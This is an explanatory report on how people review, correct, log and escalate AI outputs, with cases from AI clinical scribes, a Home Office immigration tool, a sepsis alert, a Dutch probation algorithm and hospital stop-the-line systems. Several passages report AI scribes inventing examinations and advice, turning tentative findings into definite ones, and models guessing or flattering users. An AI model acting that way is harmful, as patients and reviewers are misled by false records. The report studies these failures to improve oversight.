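A pause is useful when the decision is hard to undo and the reviewer has something to do during the pause. Asking the caseworker to "Enter the currency shown on the payslip" makes them look at the payslip, while "Confirm that you have reviewed this case" only adds a click. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about AI agents that ask permission for each step, argue for friction at a few strategic points and warn of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

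Alerts have the same problem. Suppose a warning appears on 400 of the day's drafts, including 30 of the 60 wrong ones. More than nine in ten warnings are false, and reviewers soon learn that dismissing them is nearly always right. If they take only 40% of the warnings on wrong drafts seriously, they find 12 errors. A narrower rule might flag 40 drafts, 16 of them wrong. If reviewers take 80% of those 16 warnings seriously, they find about 13 errors with a tenth of the interruptions.

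The safety-net alert in German breast screening was selective in this way, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Few warnings in a benefits office will matter as much as finding a cancer, so the office can tolerate fewer false ones.

Asking reviewers to judge first is harder to recommend, since it didn't help in the heart sound experiment. It makes most sense for someone who already has the evidence in mind. A Nevada referee could write down a provisional ruling at the end of the hearing, before running the tool, which would take a minute or so. A doctor who drafted every reply before seeing the AI's version would have no use for the AI. But a doctor could still read the patient's message before the draft appears, which takes a few seconds and gives the doctor a chance to think of the question about pregnancy.

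### Notes that an AI wrote

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. These notes are harder to check than drafted replies because they are longer and much of the source was speech.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. AI models flagged possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% after the researchers set aside invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. Two clinicians examined samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

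Two of the products described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the standard used to judge errors. The same model upheld 79% of a sample of possible errors when given a lenient instruction, but 9.3% when given a strict one. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare two suppliers' error rates unless both come from the same test.

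A Dutch cardiology clinic reported in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that its AI scribe had turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), an error that is easy to spot. The same scribe wrote "continue chemotherapy" as the cardiologist's advice after a patient had talked about their cancer history. The second error is more dangerous because it reads like something a doctor might have written.

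Omissions are even harder to catch. In the Davis pilot, physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the 356 notes they assessed and invented content in 11.5%. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites an evaluation of 100 AI-written clinical summaries, of which 25 had omissions and two had hallucinations. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported. Reviewers could keep a short checklist of these three items beside the note.

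An AI note can also cover every topic and still change the meaning. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. One complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Others had seen a draft attribute a spouse's transplant to the patient, or had to add that the patient denied a symptom because the draft omitted the denial.

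Clinicians catch some of these shifts. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final notes. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained hedging words where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all of theirs. The most frequent swap was "likely" for "possibly". The comparison can't show how many false certainties remained in the final notes, because nobody checked them against what the clinicians had said.

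### How much editing happens

Physicians in the Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. Some of that range must reflect personal taste, so a low figure doesn't prove that a physician was careless.

The physicians also found that 5.3% of the drafts they assessed had an error that could do serious harm. If physicians edited those drafts as often as the others, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have gone into the record unedited with such an error. The real number is probably lower, because physicians who notice an error will usually edit the draft, but some will have edited a draft without noticing its error. The physicians were also volunteers assessing drafts from their own visits, and couldn't report an omission if they had forgotten the missing detail.

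Notes seem to turn out better when clinicians put work into them. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI. But that work takes time. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of emergency departments, found that 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI spent about as long editing either way, a median of 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. They finished AI notes hours earlier because they started them earlier. A manager who books more patients because they expect an AI scribe to save several minutes per note may leave clinicians less time for review.

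### From note to transcript and back

Without a transcript, the clinician checks the note against memory. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that this check often happens later, perhaps after several similar consultations. By the end of the afternoon, a doctor may not remember which patient mentioned weight loss.

Links from each sentence of a note to the transcript let a doctor compare the two instead of relying on memory. They work well against invented content. A doctor who clicks on "physical examination: rash on left arm" and finds only "I can't examine you over the phone" will delete the line. At six seconds a click, checking a 30-sentence note takes three minutes, so most doctors will check only a few sentences. These should be the ones that cover medicines, diagnoses, findings and plans.

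The links don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence can't have a link. To find omissions, the reviewer has to check which parts of the conversation are missing from the note. Software could help by greying out the parts of the transcript that the note covers, so that the rest stands out. This would need testing, since AI checkers, like people, seem to have trouble noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues discuss this problem in their companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

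The transcript can be wrong too. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a simulation with interpreted consultations, two scribes carried over 55% and 60% of the interpreter's mistakes. For mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the figures were 80% and 100%. A clinician who follows the link from the note to the transcript won't catch these mistakes, because the transcript contains them too. Some clinicians at Irvine end the visit by summarising the plan aloud, problem by problem, which gives the scribe a cleaner source. If they use plain language, the patient can also correct the summary.

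Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, argue that source links help reviewers only if they have the time, knowledge and authority to use them. Their evidence comes from discussions on Reddit, so it can't show how common the problem is, but the argument applies to any of these screens. A nurse who can see that a discharge summary omits the reason for a drug change still has to find someone who knows it.

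### What the model itself can do

Reviewers would have less to catch if the model left a blank instead of guessing, and leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. It calls this the hallucination rate. In November 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Its figures from late October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

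These rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of leaving a blank when it fails to answer correctly, so they are not error rates. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, an invented score. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and leaves 16 blank, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. The one with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and leaves 38 blank, so under 3% of its answers are wrong. The second model makes more work for the caseworker, who has 38 blanks to fill, but the caseworker can see which questions still need an answer. The test covers general knowledge, so an office would have to repeat it on its own files.

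A model can state its uncertainty specifically enough that the reviewer knows what to check. "The payslip doesn't state a currency in the field I read, and I assumed pounds" directs the caseworker to the right line, while "Some information may be incomplete" is true of every case. The clinicians at Irvine wanted scribes to use cautious wording by default because they expected to make fewer corrections that way. That would be a mistake if the model hedged everything, because a doctor couldn't tell whether a "possibly" came from the conversation or whether the software adds it to every diagnosis.

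Reviewers can also question a model that accepts follow-up messages. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found the system overconfident at times, but it often corrected its hallucinations when they challenged it. Such corrections are useful only if the model also keeps its answer when the cardiologist is wrong. If a model backs down whenever a doctor asks "are you sure?", its reply will seem to confirm the doubt even when the first answer was correct. If it responds with three new arguments, it may wear down a doctor who was right. The most helpful reply shows the source passage again and states whether it supports the claim. Commercial pressure may discourage such replies, because research cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that people prefer models that flatter them.

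The developers' own guidance broadly encourages the right behaviour. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about how confident it is and to give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear. If Claude thinks a decision is mistaken, it should say so and then respect the person's choice. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has listed honesty and transparency among five core values, along with human agency. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance and now relies more on the model's judgement.

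Judging by the 50% and 59% figures, neither document guarantees the behaviour. A supplier can also add instructions to the model that a clinic may never see. Before buying, the clinic could test the product on 20 cases, each with a crucial fact removed, and count how many drafts mention the gap.

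## How should rejections and corrections be made and recorded?

A caseworker who notices the euro sign on the payslip still has to reject the recommendation to cut the claimant's housing support. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a click and a typed explanation, some caseworkers who have doubts will accept.

Suppose that wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a recommendation would do equal harm. If both choices take the same effort, a caseworker should reject whenever they think the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Extra work on one side moves that threshold:

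chance of error at which rejecting seems worthwhile = (1 + extra effort of rejecting ÷ harm of a wrong decision) ÷ 2.

If the effort matters two-fifths as much to the caseworker as the harm, the threshold for rejecting a recommendation rises from a 50% to a 70% chance that it is wrong. The caseworker then lets through some recommendations that they believe are probably wrong. The effort could matter even more relative to the harm at the end of a long shift, because the caseworker does the typing while the claimant suffers the harm.

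The extra effort required to override an AI output also prevents some mistaken overrides. A hospital might reasonably want doctors to think twice before dismissing a warning about a lethal dose, but it should deliberately choose which decisions require that effort.

### The Home Office tool

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to people's records and gives staff a prioritised list of cases, each with an immigration action to consider next. An official accepts the recommended action if it is appropriate and rejects it if not.

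Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection. Privacy International argues that both features push officials towards accepting. The longer period could instead encourage rejections, since a choice that is easier to undo feels safer to make. But it still leaves officials less time to undo a mistaken acceptance, which could lead to enforcement action against someone.

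The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the department's side of a dispute about how much of this material it could withhold. The department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system for it to take effect. The department also checks a random sample of data from the tool's rules and features every year.

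None of these points contradicts Privacy International's account, so the published evidence indicates that officials had to write a reason only when they rejected a recommendation. That evidence is one campaign group's reading of partly redacted documents from 2024, and the department may have changed the screen since.

The department's reply weakens the argument that officials rubber-stamp recommendations. Entering the action separately gives someone another chance to notice a mistake, and if the same official does both steps, accepting a recommendation may not take less work overall than rejecting one. But the department could have a target for cases cleared even if it has none for acceptances, and the yearly sample, as described, tests the tool and its data, not the officials' choices. Neither side has given the share of recommendations that officials reject, so outsiders can't tell how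 much the unequal effort matters.

Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the ICO in August 2025, alleged "design nudges" towards acceptance. The ICO doesn't appear to have announced an outcome. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC in October among the tools the Home Office was trialling or using.

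### Asking for reasons on both sides

The obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for a reason for every decision. In the invented benefits office, reviewers who quickly check all 2,000 drafts reject about 55 a day, of which 36 are wrong and 19 are right. Suppose typing a reason takes 30 seconds and choosing a category takes three.

| Rule | Time per day | Extra effort to reject a draft |
|---|---|---|
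| Typed reason for rejections only | 28 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Typed reason for every decision | 16.7 hours | None |
| Typed reason for rejections and a random 5% of acceptances | 76 minutes | 28.5 seconds on average |
| One-tap category for every decision | 100 minutes | None |
| One-tap category for every decision, and a typed reason for a random 5% of all decisions | 150 minutes | None |

Typing a reason for every decision would take more than a third of the office's 48 hours of review time. Asking reviewers to explain a random share of their acceptances would take much less time and give some information about why they accept. But it would barely change the incentive to accept, because a reviewer who wants to avoid typing would still do better by accepting.

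The last rule seems best for this office. It takes about 5% of review time, treats both choices alike and still collects some explanations in the reviewers' own words. The request for a typed reason should appear after the reviewer has decided, so nobody can avoid it by choosing the other button. Reviewers should also be able to type a reason whenever they want.

The categories for acceptance should describe what the reviewer checked, such as "compared with the payslip" or "read the draft only". The list needs to include "read the draft only", or people in a hurry will choose "compared with the payslip" without having checked it. Even one tap per message may be too much for a doctor answering 40 messages, so the clinic could ask about a random few instead.

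Rejecting a draft takes more work than accepting it, even if both require a reason, because the doctor then has to write a reply, which takes far longer than explaining the rejection. The reject button could open a blank reply beside the patient's message, or let the doctor keep the sound sentences, but some of the extra work will remain.

### What prescribers typed

For decades, hospitals have asked doctors why they override software alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, the ordering software shows an alert, and many systems require a reason before the doctor can continue. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI, but the doctor's position is similar to that of someone reviewing an AI output.

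In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle and colleagues (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres for American veterans. Prescribers had to give a reason for overriding alerts classed as critical, but 53% of the responses contained no real reason. Only 20% of the reasons for critical alerts were useful to the pharmacists who had to verify the orders.

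Menus also have problems. *Structured Override Reasons for Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Electronic Health Records* (Wright et al., 2019) found 177 different reasons in the menus at ten American sites, with between 3 and 100 at a single site. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of overrides: the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction wasn't clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Selecting "will monitor" doesn't ensure that anyone follows up, for example by ordering a blood test.

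A reviewer can make a good decision but record a poor reason for it. A doctor who dismisses a drug-interaction warning and types "ok" may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, but an auditor or pharmacist can't learn that from "ok". An office should therefore offer a short menu of perhaps five or six reasons and remove any that nobody acts on. Software could also suggest a reason based on what the reviewer changed, such as "wrong figure" when a caseworker replaces "£" with "€". Having an AI write the full explanation is riskier, because it gives the reviewer another fluent draft that they may accept without checking.

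### A minimal record

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, says organisations should log each override and the reasons for it. An office that logged only overrides would have no record of when reviewers wrongly accepted the AI's output, and every entry would look like a reviewer correcting the AI. Elsewhere, the toolkit calls for a broader log of reviewers' decisions and what they considered, and warns that reviewers can introduce errors themselves.

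Eight fields are enough for most purposes, with a case number to link them to the file. They might look like this for the payslip.

| Field | Entry | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Drafting model 4.2, payslip reader 1.9 | Which other cases the same fault could affect |
| Input | Payslip image, and the fields as they stood that morning, with currency blank | Whether the data were wrong or the AI misused them |
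| AI output | Earnings £1,400, cut the payment | What the reviewer had to judge |
| First judgement | Earnings about £1,200, no change | Whether the reviewer changed their mind after seeing the output |
| Final decision | Rejected, payment unchanged | How often reviewers depart from the AI |
| Reason | Wrong figure: euros read as pounds | Which faults keep coming back |
| Time spent | 74 seconds | Whether reviewers generally have time to open the source |
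| Later outcome | Tax data confirmed earnings of about £1,200 | Whether the decision was right |

The software can fill in all of the record except the first judgement, the reason and sometimes the outcome. It should save the input as it was at the time. If the record only links to the live file and someone later corrects the currency, an auditor will see correct data beside a recommendation they can't explain.

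Managers can tell useful corrections from mistaken overrides by comparing the AI output, the final decision and the later outcome. In the invented office, 19 of the 55 daily rejections are mistaken. A manager who read only the reasons for the rejections would miss this, because people give plausible reasons for mistaken overrides too.

The first judgement shows a different kind of right-to-wrong change. Say the office has 500 cases with a first judgement and a known outcome, and reviewers changed their answer in 40 of them after seeing the AI's. If 28 changes were from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, there was a net gain of 16 correct decisions. Without the first judgement, the 12 would look like any other false acceptances, and the office might then give reviewers more time or better evidence. But these reviewers had already reached the right answer and then abandoned it, as many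 doctors did in the heart sound experiment, so more up-to-date information about the AI's reliability would probably help them more.

Asking reviewers for a first judgement on every case takes too long for most offices and may change how people decide. A small random sample is enough for this purpose, along with cases where the reviewer forms a view anyway, as a Nevada referee does at the end of a hearing.

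The later outcome is the hardest field to fill, because appeals and return visits reveal only some errors. A blank field therefore must not count as a correct decision. Random audits can fill in some of the blanks.

### Where a correction has to go

Rejecting the draft protects the claimant this month. But if the file still gives the figure 1,400 with no currency, the system will probably recommend the same cut next month, perhaps to a caseworker who doesn't open the payslip.

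The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how difficult it became to correct errors after the Home Office introduced Helios, a border watch-list system that wasn't an AI tool, on 2 October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Staff using Helios couldn't amend records themselves and had to report errors to whoever owned the original data, but the department had given them no dedicated way to do so. It also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

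In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the relevant records. Others may have reported nothing because they didn't know how. The department introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The 87 requests would therefore have been a very poor guide to the number of errors. The ICO found that the failings could have led officers to wrongly detain people for further checks.

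In the payslip case, the caseworker should correct the currency in the claimant's file and keep the old value visible in the history. If a letter about the cut has already gone out, the claimant needs a new one.

The wrong figure may also have reached the council tax support team, an overpayment calculation or an AI summary of the file. The office needs a list of the systems that receive each field, so that it can send the correction everywhere the error went. In a clinic, an invented instruction to "continue chemotherapy" could reach a referral letter and another hospital's records within a day, and somebody has to contact that hospital to correct it.

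Some errors involve more than one person's file. According to EIN, an immigration law website, the Guardian reported in March 2024 that "merged identities" had caused errors in more than 76,000 people's records in Atlas, the Home Office's casework system. If a caseworker removes a stranger's photograph from one file, the stranger's own file may need attention too.

The team that maintains the payslip reader needs to know that it ignores currencies. The team can then use the version number and saved inputs to search for every draft since the last update that used a payslip with no currency recorded, including drafts that reviewers accepted. One caseworker's rejection can therefore help other people whose drafts contained errors that nobody noticed.

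One form, opened from the "reject" button with the case number already filled in, can send the correction to the file's owner and report the fault to the maintenance team, so that the caseworker doesn't have to make three separate reports. A named person should be responsible for each task, and the caseworker should be able to see whether they have dealt with it.

Corrections shouldn't change the model automatically. If the office used all of its reviewers' rejections as training examples, about a third of those examples would be wrong. The ICO recommends having a way to re-review or overturn reviewers' decisions, for example if one reviewer's decisions are unsound. Someone should check each correction against the source before the maintenance team acts on it.

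### What the record costs

Storing the records costs little. The hypothetical office would create about 500,000 of them in a year of 250 working days. Even if each one included a picture of the payslip and took up one megabyte, the total would be only 500 gigabytes.

The greater drawback is the risk to privacy. A second copy of a patient's messages or a claimant's payslips can also be lost, and reviewers may add details about relatives or neighbours in a text box. The record can instead link to a fixed, dated version of the document in the main file, but this works only while that version is kept. The maintenance team can often work from an example with the name removed, but the person correcting the file needs to know whose it is, which is why the instruction to border staff was so damaging. Those staff needed a secure form for sending personal details to the few people authorised to see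 them.

The record also holds data about staff, including how long each caseworker had a file open. A team average of 20 seconds may show that the caseload is too high, but 20 seconds on one file could mean that the caseworker was careless or had dealt with the same claimant the day before. A file may also be open while nobody is looking at it. If managers use individual times against people, caseworkers can leave one file open while they read another, and the office will no longer know how long review takes.

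## When should a case be escalated, and who can stop the workflow?

Escalation means passing a case or a concern to someone with more time, expertise or authority. A caseworker may doubt one blurred payslip, notice that the software keeps reading euros as pounds, or discover that claimants are losing rent money today because of that error, and each of these problems needs a different person. An office with a single "report a problem" inbox will probably treat each message as a separate doubtful case, and may never notice that 40 of them have the same cause.

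The times below are suggestions for the invented benefits office.

| | Doubtful case | Repeated fault | Possible harm now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A blurred payslip, and a draft that cuts the payment | The third euro payslip this week read as pounds | Dozens of wrong cuts since an overnight update |
| Who receives it | Senior caseworker on duty | Team that maintains the system | Duty manager, who can suspend the workflow |
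| Answer due | Same day | One working day | 15 minutes |
| Meanwhile | The office holds the draft and keeps paying the old amount | Reviewers open every payslip that has no currency recorded | No draft of that type goes out |

A doctor who doubts an AI-drafted reply about nausea needs to be able to reach a colleague or pharmacist before the end of the session. In the meantime, a person needs to write the patient a short message saying when she can expect an answer and which symptoms shouldn't wait for one.

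A case that misses its deadline should move up to the next person on the rota. If it drops back into the queue with the AI's recommendation still attached, a tired colleague may simply accept the recommendation. The senior caseworker also needs time to handle escalated cases. If reviewers ask for help with 2% of the office's 2,000 daily drafts and each request takes ten minutes, the requests will take nearly seven hours a day, which is more than one person's whole review time.

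Whoever receives a serious concern must be able to act on it. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, whose grading algorithm in 2020 gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### Asking a second person

The second person on a doubtful case can work from the first reviewer's decision or judge the case independently. Seeing the decision saves time, because they can go straight to the disputed line, but it also makes them more likely to agree. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. If the second always agrees with the first, the two reviews together still catch only 60%.

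Breast screening has a well-developed system for escalating cases. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that when the usual two readers disagree about a mammogram, the European standard is for a third reader, the arbiter, to decide. European guidelines make no recommendation on whether the second reader should be blind to the first reader's decision, and British software lets second readers look it up.

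*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* gives a reason to hide the first reader's decision from the second reader. Second readers who could see it seemed to copy some of the recalls. When both readers choose recall, the woman goes for more tests without an arbiter seeing her images. A second reader who couldn't see the first decision might have called the images normal, sending the case to an arbiter who might have spared her the tests. The effect on the number of cancers found was unclear, and the result doesn't apply to programmes that recall every woman whose readers disagree.

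An independent second reader finds more cancers but also increases recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in a Dutch region with blinded reading, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%, which is seven or eight extra recalls for each extra cancer.

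The arbiter's decision is final. The NHS image-reading guidance, *Breast screening*, allows two advanced radiographic practitioners to do the double reading but requires a single arbiter to be a third reader at consultant level. Some services have used a small panel instead, according to *Arbitration guidance*, a 2016 NHS document no longer in force.

Using AI as one of the two readers shifts work to these senior people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that human readings before arbitration would fall by 46.4%, but that arbitration readings would rise by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would still fall by 32.1%. The paper's totals imply that it counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings. A hospital with plenty of ordinary readers and one overworked consultant could therefore reduce its total reading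 time and still develop a queue for arbitration.

The AI's threshold affects the length of that queue. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI sent 1,345 examinations (12.4%) to senior readers for extra review. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have sent 896 examinations, including ten of the 11 cancers. The senior readers dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used.

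In a benefits office, the second reviewer should start from the payslip without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's recommendation, because the same AI draft can mislead both reviewers in the same way. At four minutes each, independent second reviews of the 60 or so daily decisions that stop someone's payment would take four hours. The office has enough staff time for that, but not for a second review of all 2,000 daily decisions. If the two reviewers disagree and no arbiter is free, the office should choose the option that is easier to reverse, which usually means continuing to pay.

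### Nurses and a sepsis alert

Stop authority is the recognised power to suspend an AI-supported workflow, with a fallback ready. Unlike an override, which changes one case, a stop affects every case until somebody restarts the system.

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) confirms the pause and examines whether alert counts from four health systems, including Michigan's, supported the nurses' complaint.

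Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell 35%, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so the pause may have stopped some useful warnings. The remaining patients were also sicker on average, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. But the routines that followed an alert were mostly designed for bacterial sepsis and may not have suited COVID-19, so even a correct alert could have led a nurse to do the wrong thing.

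An automatic threshold might have prompted a check sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients setting off alerts reached 15% in the third week of the outbreak. A rule requiring action at one and a half times the usual rate would have applied then, perhaps about a week before Michigan's pause. That estimate is made in hindsight, and Michigan's own figures may have moved differently. The nurses also noticed without a threshold, and someone with the power to turn off the alerts listened to them.

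The need remains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 inpatient encounters at four large US health systems and finds that the model's second version still has a high alert burden, with wide differences between institutions.

### Seven months to pause a probation algorithm

Michigan's alerts were about as easy to stop as any system could be, because clinicians could go on examining patients without them. The Dutch probation services had more difficulty with OxRec, an algorithm that estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. Probation officers use the result when they advise prosecutors, courts and prisons.

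The services' software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which overstated the risk for people outside prison and understated it for people inside. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 where the published model had 0.571. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) used simulations to estimate that, if the services had implemented the model properly, about 21% of assessments of general reoffending would have fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6%.

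| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The services start using OxRec, with the errors already in the software |
| July 2025 | The inspectorate warns the services' boards |
| Autumn 2025 | The services correct the swapped formulas |
| December 2025 | The inspectorate delivers its final report |
| 12 February 2026 | The report becomes public, and the services pause OxRec |

Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the junior justice minister, gives the official reason for the delay. Pausing OxRec changed the daily work of many probation officers, and the services needed time to agree on new working methods. The services had told the inspectorate that a halt would seriously disrupt their work.

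Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reports that OxRec is used about 44,000 times a year, so officers probably ran it about 25,000 more times between the warning and the pause. The autumn correction will have reduced the errors in later results. But seven months is a long time to take to write a fallback, and the services could have written one in 2018.

Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response, describes a simple fallback while OxRec is paused. Officers still make a structured judgement from a questionnaire and interviews, but a colleague checks it instead of the algorithm. The services agreed the pause with the prosecutors, courts and prison service that receive their advice. But an internal podcast had prepared officers poorly for working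 without the algorithm. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the podcast had told them their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

Rechecking past advice has proved harder. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, nobody can establish whether the errors changed any officer's advice, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. This is partly a failure of record-keeping. Officers were supposed to use OxRec as a "mirror" for a judgement they had already formed, so a record of that first judgement would have shown when they changed their minds. The services could also rerun the corrected formulas wherever they still have the inputs, then recheck the advice, starting with people still in custody whose category changes.

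The services want to resume using OxRec, but only after checking the whole software implementation. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, also rejects the inspectorate's criticism that the model relies on old Swedish data, and points to a published revision for Dutch use (NL Times, 2026). That dispute is separate from the problem of the swapped formulas.

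### Doing the work by hand

The invented benefits office would be in a worse position than the Dutch services if it stopped everything at once:

growth in backlog per day = cases arriving − (staff hours × 60 ÷ minutes per case by hand).

If a decision takes 20 minutes without the AI, eight reviewers working six hours each can make 144 a day. The other 1,856 cases each day join the backlog, which passes 9,000 by the end of the first week. A manager who has worked this out will hesitate to stop the workflow, even with good evidence for stopping it.

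The office can make stopping the workflow manageable by deciding beforehand which cases can wait. It can delay the 60 decisions a day that would end a payment, and continue paying the old amount. This takes almost no staff time, although some people will receive too much. New claimants may have no money, so their cases come first. If there are 100 a day, they take 33 of the 48 available staff hours. Routine renewals can wait a week or two, provided nobody's payment lapses while they wait.

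Staff also need blank forms, a way to get the original documents without going through the AI, and practice. The EDPS describes how inadequately trained Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automated system in emergencies, which contributed to two fatal crashes. A benefits team could work without the AI for one morning a month. This would keep staff in practice and give the office a measured figure to replace the guessed 20 minutes.

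### Letting anyone stop the line

At Toyota's car plants, any assembly worker can stop the production line to keep a defect from going further. The signal is called an andon and was once a cord but is now a button, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *How Can Andons Improve Patient Safety?* Executives from Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital, watched a worker stop the line in 2002. Cathie Furman, a nurse and senior vice president, noticed that people came running to help, whereas in a hospital somebody would have shouted.

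Virginia Mason introduced its own version, the Patient Safety Alert, that autumn. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* recounts that some people worried mistakes in medicine were so common that the hospital would never restart the line. The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, went ahead and made senior executives drop what they were doing to respond. An executive could dismiss an alert only if Furman agreed, and Kaplan decided if she was unsure.

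At first, the hospital accepted only "significant" events, and staff and executives spent so long arguing about what was significant that they delayed the repairs. In February 2005 the hospital began to accept all safety concerns and sort them by severity. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) gives the deadlines for each severity level.

| Level | Share of alerts | Resolve within | Rough number a month in late 2014 |
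|---|---|---|---|
| Red: serious harm, or the risk of it | 1% | 24 hours | 9 |
| Orange: less severe, often involving several departments | 8% | 72 hours | 70 |
| Yellow: slips and hidden hazards | 91% | One week | 800 |

The last column is approximate because it applies the earlier shares to the 879 alerts a month reported in Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. It still shows why the hospital could keep running. A yellow alert might concern an out-of-date tuna sandwich or a slow lift, neither of which would stop surgery. Only the red alerts, roughly two a week, automatically called in a senior executive. Since 2007, the hospital has been unable to close a red alert until a board committee is satisfied with the remedy.

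Staff at Virginia Mason reported the 50,000th alert in September 2014, and liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. These are the hospital's own figures, published by an institute that teaches its methods, and there is no comparison hospital. Virginia Mason had also begun to apologise to injured patients early and cover their extra costs, which could explain part of the fall in claims. The number of alerts is a better measure of staff's willingness to report than of harm prevented.

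The right to stop work didn't prevent the hospital's best-known error either. In November 2004, two years after the system began, a technician filled a syringe with clear antiseptic instead of clear contrast dye. A radiologist injected it into Mary McClinton, and she died. Some staff had seen the unlabelled bowls before and wondered whether they were safe. "But the wondering hadn't gone any further," a senior doctor said. Fear of speaking up was part of the problem across the hospital, and a formal right to stop work does little to reduce that fear.

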